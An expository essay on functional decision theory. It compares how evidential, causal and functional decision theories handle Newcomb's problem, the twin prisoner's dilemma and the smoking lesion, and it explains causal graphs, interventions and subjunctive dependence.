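# Functional Decision Theory: Subjunctive Dependence and the Choice of Intervention Point

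## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and the older decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In ordinary cases, the competing theories recommend the same choice. They recommend different choices in some cases where something in the world tends to match the agent's choice but isn't caused by it. The usual example is a predictor who forecast what the agent would do and acted on that forecast.

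Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a way to choose in such cases and as an alternative to two older theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, but their argument is about rational choice in general and draws on a philosophical literature dating from the late 1960s. FDT takes most of its formal apparatus from CDT and changes one part of it, so this section describes the older theories first.

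### Expected utility

Suppose an agent can put a number on how much she values each possible outcome. That number is the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an act *a* is then a sum over outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = P(o₁ if a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ if a) × U(o₂) + …

All the theories in this dispute tell the agent to pick the act with the highest sum.

The words "if a" are easy to overlook. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She is better off having had the fun whether she passes or fails, so she concludes that she should not study. She mistakenly ignores the effect of studying on her chances of passing. Given 90% confidence that she will pass if she studies and 20% if she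 doesn't, the expected utility is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

Nobody disputes that correction, but people disagree about what "the probability of passing if I study" means. It can be read in several ways, which give different probabilities in some problems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe choosing a reading as choosing a hypothetical, the imagined version of the world that the agent uses to evaluate an option. On their account, EDT, CDT and FDT all use the formula above but construct the hypotheticals differently.

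### Three problems

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing. She has already made her prediction and left. Dollars stand for utility here and in the other two problems.

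| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

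These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his view, the prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, provided the million depends on some process from which one could have predicted the choice. A good process would be to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does, and the most readily available replica of a person is another person.

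Lewis also worked out how accurate the replica must be for the puzzle to arise. Suppose the agent computes expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities. Let *r* be the thousand divided by the million, and let *p* be the average of her confidence that the process will match her if she takes the thousand and her confidence that it will match her if she declines. Declining has the higher expected utility whenever *p* exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 0.5005 with these payoffs. The predictor therefore need only be slightly better than a coin toss, not 99% accurate as in the story. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) cites Sobel and Bermúdez as critics of Lewis's identification of the two problems. Sobel accepts that many cases fit both descriptions but doubts that the thesis holds in general, while Bermúdez sees a deeper structural conflict between the problems.

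The smoking lesion comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. The two go together because of an arterial lesion, which makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent who can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (As Schwarz's textbook recounts, tobacco companies once promoted a story of much this shape, with a gene in place of the lesion, in the hope that people who believed it would go on smoking.)

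### Conditioning on the act

Evidential decision theory reads "the probability of the outcome if I do this" as a conditional probability, which probability theory already defines: P(o | a) is the probability that *o* and *a* both hold, divided by the probability of *a*. The formula becomes

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summing over the outcomes o.

The agent evaluates an act by supposing she has learned that she performed it, then updating her other beliefs as she would on any other news. Learning that she had one-boxed would make her 99% sure that the box is full. Her expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes one box. She cooperates with her twin because learning that she had cooperated would imply that her twin had too. She refrains from smoking because learning that she smoked would suggest that she has the lesion.

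The definition divides by P(a), so it gives no value for an act the agent is certain she will not perform, a gap that matters later in the debate. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves such acts out of consideration.

### Asking what the act would bring about

Many philosophers think the evidential agent in the lesion case has confused a sign of health with a means to it. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a letter he had written in 1972, proposed a repair. An act can be evidence for a good state without contributing anything to it, and in his view only an ostrich would treat that as a reason to act. He replaced the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional:

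EU(a) = Σ P(if I did a, o would happen) × U(o).

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice does not affect the contents of box B. An agent who follows causal decision theory therefore assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whether she imagines taking one box or two, so two-boxing has an expected payoff exactly $1,000 higher for any *p*. The same reasoning leads her to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

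Stalnaker's reading also works for an agent who does not know which causal explanation is true. He imagined a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a shared genetic disposition explains the statistics. The conditional probability of cancer given smoking combines the two hypotheses, but the probability that the man would get cancer if he smoked counts against smoking only to the extent that he believes smoking causes cancer.

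Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal and made it widely known in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they called the evidential sum "value", which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and the causal sum "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. Other versions of CDT avoid conditionals. In Lewis's version, the agent divides her probability among "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She works out how good the act would be under each hypothesis and averages the results. All these versions recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

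### Causal graphs and the do operator

Yudkowsky and Soares formulate CDT using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The graph and a probability distribution over the variables together support two operations that are easy to confuse.

In the hypothetical causal graph rain → wet road → skid, it rains on 20% of days, the road is wet on 95% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, and a passing cyclist skids 10% of the time on a wet road and 1% on a dry one. Someone who sees a wet road should raise her probability of rain from 20% to about 83%, and her probability of a skid to 10%. This is conditioning, which updates the probabilities of both the causes and the effects of what she observes.

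Now suppose she wets the road herself with a hose. The skid again has a probability of 10%, but the probability of rain stays at 20%, because hosing the road is not evidence of rain. This is an intervention, written do(wet road = yes). To carry it out on the graph, she deletes the arrows that lead into the chosen variable, sets the variable to its new value, and recomputes the probabilities of only the variables downstream. The variable an agent sets in this way under a decision theory is that theory's intervention point.

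For CDT the intervention point is the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(act = a)) × U(o).

If the agent has observed something, she conditions on it and then intervenes. CDT relies on the agent already having a causal graph. Pearl gives a detailed account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment.

The smoking lesion problem also needs only three variables, arranged as lesion → smoking and lesion → cancer. Suppose that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of the rest. The two operations then give the agent very different probabilities of having the lesion.

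| | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she refrains | Expected utility of smoking | Expected utility of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act (EDT) | 89.2% | 10.8% | $109,000 | $892,000 |
| Intervening on the act (CDT) | 50% | 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 |

Conditioning on smoking changes the probability of the lesion, its cause, and therefore the probability of cancer, which the lesion also causes. Intervening on smoking cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. Since smoking has no arrow to cancer, she gains the $1,000 without changing her probability of cancer.

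A causal graph for Newcomb's problem has the same fork. The agent's predisposition on the day of the prediction influences both her act and the prediction, and the prediction determines whether box B is full or empty. An intervention on the act removes the predisposition's influence on it, so the contents of the box don't change.

### The dilemma of Gibbard and Harper

Newcomb's problem turns into the smoking lesion problem if we change the labels: "predisposed to two-box" becomes "has the lesion", "box B is empty" becomes "dies of cancer", and "takes both boxes" becomes "smokes". In both problems, a process that the act cannot causally affect determines whether the agent gets the million, and the act determines whether she gets the thousand.

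Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gibbard and Harper with the conclusion that a rational agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike. She either takes one box and refrains from smoking, as EDT recommends, or takes two boxes and smokes, as CDT recommends. This is uncomfortable because an agent who takes one box and smokes would do best on average across both problems, and neither theory recommends that combination.

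The usual response is to accept the second package, smoking and two-boxing. Refraining from smoking looks plainly irrational, and one-boxing has the same structure, so one-boxing is irrational too, however rich one-boxers may be. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answered the one-boxers' taunt by saying that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational and two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Some evidential theorists reach the same conclusion by a different argument. On Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", an agent can notice her own craving for a cigarette. Once she has, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. But this version of EDT also recommends taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it switches to the second package without escaping the choice between the two.

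The lesion half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the problem confused and recommend that philosophers drop it. It requires an agent who is ignorant of her own desires. It also gives the evidential agent a false picture of her situation. If everyone in a population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not correlate with the lesion among people who choose as she does. They keep the example for its historical importance and use other cases against EDT.

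Proponents of FDT also reject the analogy between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by modelling how the agent reasons, which a lesion does not do. Neither EDT nor CDT uses this difference. A causal graph with nodes for the act and the predisposition has the same shape in both problems, so the agent needs a further node to distinguish them.

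### Function, algorithm and implementation

The missing item is a mathematical function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Addition, for example, returns 7336 when given 6288 and 1048. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for finding the output. One can add the numbers column by column and carry the tens, or start at 6288 and count upwards 1,048 times. The second algorithm is much slower, but both compute the same function. An implementation is a physical system that does the computing, such as a pocket calculator, an abacus or a clerk with a pencil. Two implementations may compute the same function without using the same algorithm.

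The physical material of Lewis's replicas matters little. He wrote that a replica of the agent could be an atom-for-atom copy, but that a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus, marks on paper or neurons firing in someone else's brain might also serve.

The same distinctions apply to choosing. An agent's decision function takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns a choice. Her brain is one implementation of that function, and her act is what she physically does on one occasion. Writers do not always distinguish these terms. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, speaks of decision algorithms but represents them as functions, and notes that some purposes call for a finer notion, on which different algorithms can have all the same inputs and outputs. Treating algorithms as functions is harmless for two calculators doing a sum,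 but less so for a predictor who reaches the agent's conclusion by different reasoning, since the predictor may compute the same function without running the same algorithm.

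## How functional decision theory intervenes on the output of a decision function

Functional decision theory gives the agent's decision function its own node in her graph and intervenes on that node. To evaluate an option, she supposes that the function returns that option when given her actual beliefs, goals and observations. This changes her act and everything else in the graph that depends on the function's output, such as a good forecast of her choice. A CDT agent supposes only that her act is different, so the forecast stays the same.

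Yudkowsky and Soares describe the FDT agent as wondering what would happen if her current decision process reached a different conclusion, rather than what would happen if she used a different process. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action," but they note that FDT recommends acts, just as CDT and EDT do. The agent intervenes on her decision function only to compare those acts.

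Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the contrast in terms of types and tokens, a distinction they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A type is a general kind and a token is a single occurrence of it, so the word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter type "a". In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's defection and her twin's defection are two tokens of the same type. A CDT agent intervenes on her own token and holds her twin's fixed, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, "this function returns *defect*", which changes both tokens.

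### Where the proposal came from

Yudkowsky and Soares name several philosophers with similar ideas, including David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. They also credit Gary Drescher with a forerunner of their idea, and his book *Good and Real* (2006) is their source for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Their formula comes more directly from two proposals that circulated on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2009.

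Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S whose input X contains all its memories and sensory data. Dai evaluated a possible output Y by working out what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other output Z. Any program that calls S on X would receive Y. The change would also affect programs that never call S. A different program S′ that always gives the same output as S would return Y too, and a program that always returns the first bit of S's output would return the first bit of Y. Dai included the physical world by treating the universe as one large program with S running somewhere inside it.

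Dai's rule therefore varies the output of a program on a given input, which is very close to what FDT varies, but it doesn't use a graph. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for how the other programs would run, and he left its workings as an open problem. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that the name "updateless decision theory" came later. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a later version, in which the agent uses the beliefs she had before she observed anything to choose a whole policy.

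Within a week Yudkowsky had posted a summary of his own "timeless" theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent who follows it chooses as though she controlled the output of the abstract computation she implements, along with every other instance and simulation of it. In the full account, published a year later, he explained why a graph might need a node for a mathematical fact.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagined two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they finish. Someone has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows they work. She has not done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so she gives each number a 50% chance of appearing on each screen.

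In an ordinary causal graph, the two screens are connected only through the factory that made both calculators. Once she knows the complete initial state of each machine, facts about the factory add nothing, and the two screens are independent in the graph. She would then have to give a 25% chance to both screens showing 669,186 and a 50% chance to the screens disagreeing, which are odds nobody would bet at. Yudkowsky fixed the graph by adding a node for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. He called the node a "Platonic output" but said he was not claiming that numbers exist in a realm of their own. The node represents the agent's uncertainty about what follows from things she already believes.

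He then represented the agent's own decision in the same way, as the output of an abstract computation that describes how she decides. For each option, a timeless agent calculates the expected utility of the world supposing that this computation returns that option. She then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

FDT keeps this intervention point and states the rule more simply. According to *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the 2017 article, Yudkowsky and Soares drafted that long article first, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of material cut from early drafts. Levinstein and Soares published the shorter paper in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and it has the same intervention point.

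### The two formulas side by side

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as procedures that take an agent's model of the world and return an act:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph, and x is what she has observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the value she expects V to have given the conditions after the bar. argmaxₐ returns the available option with the highest expected value. The do operator denotes Pearl's intervention.

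In the CDT formula, the operator sets Act, a variable for what the agent's body does. In the FDT formula, it sets a variable for what FDT returns when its inputs are P, G and x. The underlining means that the values of P, G and x go into the variable's name. For example, if x is 3, Zx̲ is the variable Z3. The agent therefore intervenes on the function's output for her actual inputs, and an agent with different beliefs or a different graph would intervene on a different variable.

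A CDT agent conditions on the observation x, while an FDT agent uses x to select which variable to set. In the problems below, the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, so x drops out of both formulas.

An FDT agent needs a dependency graph G, which includes logical links as well as the causal links in a CDT agent's graph. The arrows from 678 × 987 to the two screens are logical links. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred not to require this graph. They sketch an operator called "true", which would take any mathematical sentence and adjust the agent's probabilities to a scenario in which that sentence holds. The agent could then apply it to "FDT returns *a* on my inputs" without a graph. They did not know how to define such an operator, so they reused Pearl's operator and assumed that someone supplies the graph.

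Levinstein and Soares allow for an agent who is unsure which graph is right. She gives each candidate graph a probability, calculates an option's expected utility on each graph, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. They make the same allowance for CDT.

The two theories are otherwise the same. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher James Joyce's 1999 theorem that any agent whose preferences and beliefs satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility. The theorem doesn't specify how the agent should construct her hypotheticals, so they conclude that it supports FDT as much as it supports CDT.

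### A model that contains its own output

The name of the variable that an FDT agent sets includes her whole model, and the model includes the variable. Such a model may seem impossible to write down, because it would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the second recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, published in 1938. It shows how to build a data structure or program that contains an accurate representation of itself and can work with it. Programmers call the technique "quining", and it also works in English:

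> Write out the following words and then repeat them in quotation marks: "Write out the following words and then repeat them in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces exactly the text above, including the quotation marks. The text contains a quotation of one half and an instruction to use it twice, so it doesn't need to contain a full copy of itself. Likewise, an agent's model can contain a short recipe for reconstructing the model, and the variable's name can use that recipe.

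A different suspicion of circularity is that the agent would have to know what she will choose before she could work out what to choose. She doesn't, because a variable can stand for an unknown value, as the node for 678 × 987 did. She sets the variable to each option in turn, compares the results, and the option she returns is the value that the variable stood for all along. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers to keep the two apart: the underlined expression is a variable in the agent's model, while the same expression without underlining is the act that comes out of the calculation. (All but one of the outputs she supposes are ones the function never returns on those inputs, which is a separate difficulty.)

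The decision function is deterministic, but an agent can still randomize her actions. MIRI suggests treating a random number as one of her sensory inputs, so that the same function returns different actions for different numbers.

### Newcomb's problem on both graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares call their CDT agent Carl and their FDT agent Fiona. Their graphs for Newcomb's problem are shown below, without the nodes for the payoff and the predictor's accuracy.

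- Carl: predisposition → act, and predisposition → prediction → contents of box B.
- Fiona: output of her decision function → act, and output of her decision function → prediction → contents of box B.

The arrows in Fiona's graph are arranged as in Carl's, but her graph has a node for her function's output where his has one for his predisposition. Fiona intervenes on that node, while Carl intervenes on the act.

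Carl's act has no causal effect on the contents of box B, so the probability *p* that it is full is the same whether he imagines taking one box or two. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any value of *p*, and he takes both boxes.

Fiona sets her function's output to one-boxing. Her act and the prediction are both downstream. She takes one box, the predictor foresees this with probability 0.99, and the box is full with probability 0.99:

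0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

She then sets the output to two-boxing. Now she takes both boxes, and the box is full only if the predictor made a mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. These are the same two values that an EDT agent gets by conditioning on her act. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the EDT agent's value for one-boxing, but this is a slip. They give the probability of a full box as 0.99 in that case, which makes the value $990,000.)

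Carl can work out that he will take both boxes, and so can the predictor, so he should set *p* at about 0.01. The three theories then compare like this:

| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT, with *p* = 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | Two boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Carl and Fiona agree about what two-boxing is worth, but they disagree about what Carl would have received if he had taken one box, which he never does. Yudkowsky thought the whole dispute was about acts that agents don't perform. Whatever an agent does, the result matches her theory's prediction for that act, so experience alone cannot show which theory is right about the acts she did not perform.

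Fiona can also predict her own choice, so one might object that if she is 99% sure the box is full, she should take the extra thousand as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that her confidence rests on her function returning *one-box*. When she considers two-boxing, she supposes a different output, and the prediction changes with it in her hypothetical. She reasons this way because she won't imagine her act changing while a good forecast of it stays the same, not because she believes signals travel back in time.

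The graph for the twin prisoner's dilemma is the same, except that the arrow from the function leads to the twin's act instead of the prediction. If Fiona sets the output to *cooperate*, both players cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to *defect*, both defect and she gets $1,000.

### The smoking lesion on Fiona's graph

Carl can reuse his Newcomb graph for the smoking lesion problem by changing the labels, and he smokes for the same reason that he takes two boxes. Fiona needs a different graph, with no arrow from her decision function to the cancer or the lesion, because neither depends on what the function returns.

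A lesion that makes people love smoking changes what they value, and Fiona's values are among the inputs to her decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible utility functions. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and at −$1 if she doesn't. Each utility function gives a separate calculation with its own node in the graph. The lesion determines which calculation controls her act but doesn't affect what either one returns.

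Suppose Fiona has the lesion, though she cannot tell. Let *p* be her probability of having it, and let *q* be her probability that she would smoke if she had the other utility function. Her 1% chance of avoiding the cancer with the lesion is worth $10,000 to her, and her 99% chance without it is worth $990,000. She sets the output of the calculation she is running and gets

smoke: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

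refrain: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000).

The terms that contain (1 − *p*) are the same in both lines. If she lacks the lesion, the other calculation controls her act, so what she sets here makes no difference. Smoking is therefore worth *p* × $1,000 more than not smoking. If *p* is one half and *q* is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and not smoking is worth $500,000. For Carl, the difference is the full $1,000, because he sets the act itself, whichever calculation would have produced it.

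The same reasoning leads a Fiona without the lesion to refrain, since smoking would cost her a dollar, so the correct value of *q* is 0. In a population of Fionas, everyone with the lesion would smoke and nobody else would. An onlooker who saw one of them smoke could infer that she had the lesion. Fiona could infer it from her own conclusion if she were allowed to notice which values had produced it, but under the terms of the problem she has to calculate with her utility function without knowing that it is hers.

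Ellery Eells had already objected that the lesion problem is contrived because the agent does not know her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares give this ignorance as one of their reasons for calling the problem confused, and Levinstein and Soares replace the problem with a blackmail case in which the agent knows what she wants. The lesion calculation is therefore weak evidence that FDT is right, but it shows how FDT separates the two problems.

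Yudkowsky's 2010 treatment of a similar case has the same structure. A gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, though chewing gum protects against the abscesses. In his graph, the gene affects only which computation a person's body carries out and has no arrow to any abstract computation.

### Different verdicts from different graphs

FDT's formula has no terms specifically for predictors or lesions. If Fiona used a relabeled copy of the Newcomb graph for the lesion problem, with an arrow from her function to the cancer, the formula would give $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and she would refrain. If the graph for Newcomb's problem lacked the arrow from her function to the prediction, box B would be equally likely to be full in both her hypotheticals, and she would take both boxes for the extra $1,000. If her act itself caused every correlation between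 it and the rest of the world, all three theories would give the same values.

The case for one-boxing and smoking therefore depends on drawing the arrow to the prediction and leaving out the arrow to the cancer. Yudkowsky gave a reason for treating the problems differently that does not presuppose his own theory. If a causal decision theorist could bind himself before the prediction, he would commit to taking one box, since this would cause the predictor to fill it. He would see no point in committing to avoid gum, because that would not change his genes. So even by CDT's standards, the two problems differ in a way that matters when planning ahead. But this does not show that the difference should still count after the predictor has left, when a CDT agent treats the contents of the box as settled.

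A reliable correlation is not enough to justify an arrow in an FDT agent's graph. Levinstein and Soares imagine that 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, and that a predictor looks only at the agent's eyes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because neither her eye colour nor a prediction based on it depends on her decision function's output.

In other cases, the story fits more than one graph. The philosopher Andy Egan described an agent who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares suggest that to be a psychopath is to be disposed to choose in certain ways. On that view, her decision function determines whether she is one, so the graph has an arrow from the function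 to her psychopathy, and she refrains. They acknowledge in a note that someone could instead draw a graph in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her act directly. Her function's output would then not affect whether she is a psychopath, and their argument for refraining would no longer apply.

Levinstein and Soares do rule out some graphs in principle. In an example from Joyce, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. CDT's graph has an arrow from the lesion to the agent's decision. Levinstein and Soares argue that FDT's graph can't have this arrow, because a lesion can no more cause what FDT returns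 on given inputs than it can cause the sum of two numbers. The lesion must influence the act by some other route, which Joyce's story does not specify.

They supply a route themselves. In their version, people come with a built-in tendency to shoot or to hold back, which the lesion makes more or less likely. With probability *y* this tendency settles the matter automatically, and otherwise the agent does what FDT recommends. FDT's output matters only in the remaining cases, and there the chance of having the lesion is still 20%. The expected gain from shooting is

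(1 − *y*) × (0.2 × −30 + 0.8 × 10) = 2 − 2*y*,

so FDT recommends shooting whenever *y* is less than 1.

On Joyce's figures, though, two-thirds of shooters have the lesion, and shooters average about −17, while everyone who holds back gets 0. Levinstein and Soares accept that shooters may do worse on average. They attribute this to factors that FDT's output cannot change, and say that the correct answer may differ if the story is filled in differently. Someone who thinks an agent should learn from how other shooters fare will want a different graph, and the formula does not determine which graph is correct.

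Levinstein and Soares say that an agent can infer some of the links from her conditional probabilities, but they agree that FDT needs a general account of when a prediction depends on her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no method for inferring logical links comparable to Pearl's method for causal links, and they say that finding one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

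## What subjunctive dependence means

The arrows out of the function's node in Fiona's graph stand for subjunctive dependence. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function. They want this relation to hold between an agent's decision function and a good forecast of her choice, but not between the function and a lesion.

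The model case is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Both show 7336 because that is the sum, not because a signal passes between them. Yudkowsky's example of calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune makes the same point.

They treat Newcomb's predictor in the same way. She bases her forecast on some representation of the agent, perhaps a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. A perfect representation of a deterministic agent always gives the same output as the agent. Strictly speaking, the representation, rather than the predictor, computes the agent's function. The predictor reads off the result and fills the box or leaves it empty, so her behaviour depends on the function through the representation.

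### Shared origins, coincidences and causes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that subjunctive dependence isn't just the effect of a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, so their example uses two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. These would also agree, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a mathematical structure might explain the agreement, since shared history can't.

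Two systems can also match by coincidence, without subjunctive dependence. Suppose a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so neither colour depends on the other. But if both calculators are adding the same numbers, their displays both depend on the sum. Subjunctive dependence therefore concerns particular features of a system. For example, a twin's choice may depend on the agent's decision function even though the twin's head cold does not.

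It also matters whose function is in question. If one manufacturer paints all its calculators pink, the colours in Paris and Tokyo both depend on the manufacturer's decision, but not on anything the owners decide. Similarly, in the smoking lesion problem, the cancer depends on the lesion but not on what Fiona's decision function returns.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down its output. If the calculator showed something different, she would write something different. This connection is causal, running from the screen to her eyes to her pen, but it passes the same "would be different" test as the logical link between two calculators.

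This inclusion is useful because an FDT agent often has to follow a chain with both causal and logical links. Suppose a second scribe in Tokyo copies the screen of another calculator doing the same sum. Her note depends causally on that calculator, whose output depends logically on the value of 6288 + 1048. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast depends logically on the agent's function, and the contents of box B depend causally on the forecast. If Fiona followed only the logical links, her hypotheticals would change the forecast but not the contents of box B.

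The scribe doesn't quite fit the definition, though. She is copying, which she could do without knowing how to add, so it is a stretch to call her a second system that computes the sum. The definition is better read as a sufficient condition. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it, but other things, such as the scribe, can depend on it too. She and the calculators all meet a broader test, under which something depends on a function when it would be different if the function's output were different.

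### Depending on a function and depending on each other

The graphs have an arrow from the function to each twin's act and no arrow between the acts. The written descriptions are sometimes less strict, leaving out the function and presenting the choices as dependent on each other. Yudkowsky and Soares call the behaviour of the predictor and the agent "interdependent", and Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe the outputs of the twins' algorithms as "subjunctively interdependent".

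The difference shows when one of the acts goes wrong. Suppose the agent's function returns *cooperate*, but a muscle spasm makes her press the button for *defect*. Her twin still cooperates, because the spasm didn't affect the function. If the graph had an arrow from her act to her twin's, the spasm would wrongly change both. Similarly, if someone tampered with one calculator so that it showed 3159, the other would still show 7336. Arrows in both directions between the acts would also form a loop, so an agent who updated her graph by following the arrows would end up back where she started.

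In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they posit a shared function only to simplify the exposition, and take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right. But the simplification matters because it gives the agent a variable to set that is separate from her own bodily movement. Without such a variable, she would be back at CDT's intervention point.

One could still object that the arrow points the wrong way. A calculator's wiring determines what its screen shows, and people say the wiring implements addition because of what the screen shows. On this view, the function is only a description of the physical process. An FDT agent can accept this account of how calculators work. She needs the function's node to organise her hypotheticals, so that when she imagines one working calculator giving a different sum, she imagines the other giving it too. But if the function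 is only a description, she has to explain why this description, out of the many that fit the machine, should determine what she holds fixed.

### A perfect link and a separate source of error

Newcomb's predictor is right only 99% of the time, so her forecast can't simply be a copy of the function's output. Calculators are fallible too, since a cosmic ray may strike a circuit or the observer may have imagined the number she saw. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such errors weaken the dependence without eliminating it.

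They model the weakening with an extra variable, which takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99 and "inaccurate" with probability 0.01. If the predictor is accurate, she forecasts what the function returns, and if she is inaccurate, she forecasts the opposite. The accuracy variable is therefore the only source of uncertainty in the link between the function's output and the forecast.

No arrow leads into the accuracy variable, so Fiona's intervention doesn't change it. She gives the predictor the same 99% chance of being right whichever output she supposes her function has. Oddly, the forecast depends on her function even in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, because an inaccurate predictor always predicts the opposite of the function's output. One could instead suppose that the predictor copies the function's output 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The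 predictor would still be right 99% of the time, and Fiona's expected payoffs would be the same.

Other mechanisms can produce a 99% match but give different payoffs. The predictor's model might be flawless, but the agent might accidentally do the opposite of what she decided 1% of the time. Or the predictor might forecast one-boxing for everybody in a population where 99% of people take one box.

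| Source of the 99% match | Value of returning *one-box* | Value of returning *two-box* | What FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor errs 1% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| The agent's hand slips 1% of the time | $1,000,010 | $990 | One box |
| The predictor always forecasts one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Two boxes |

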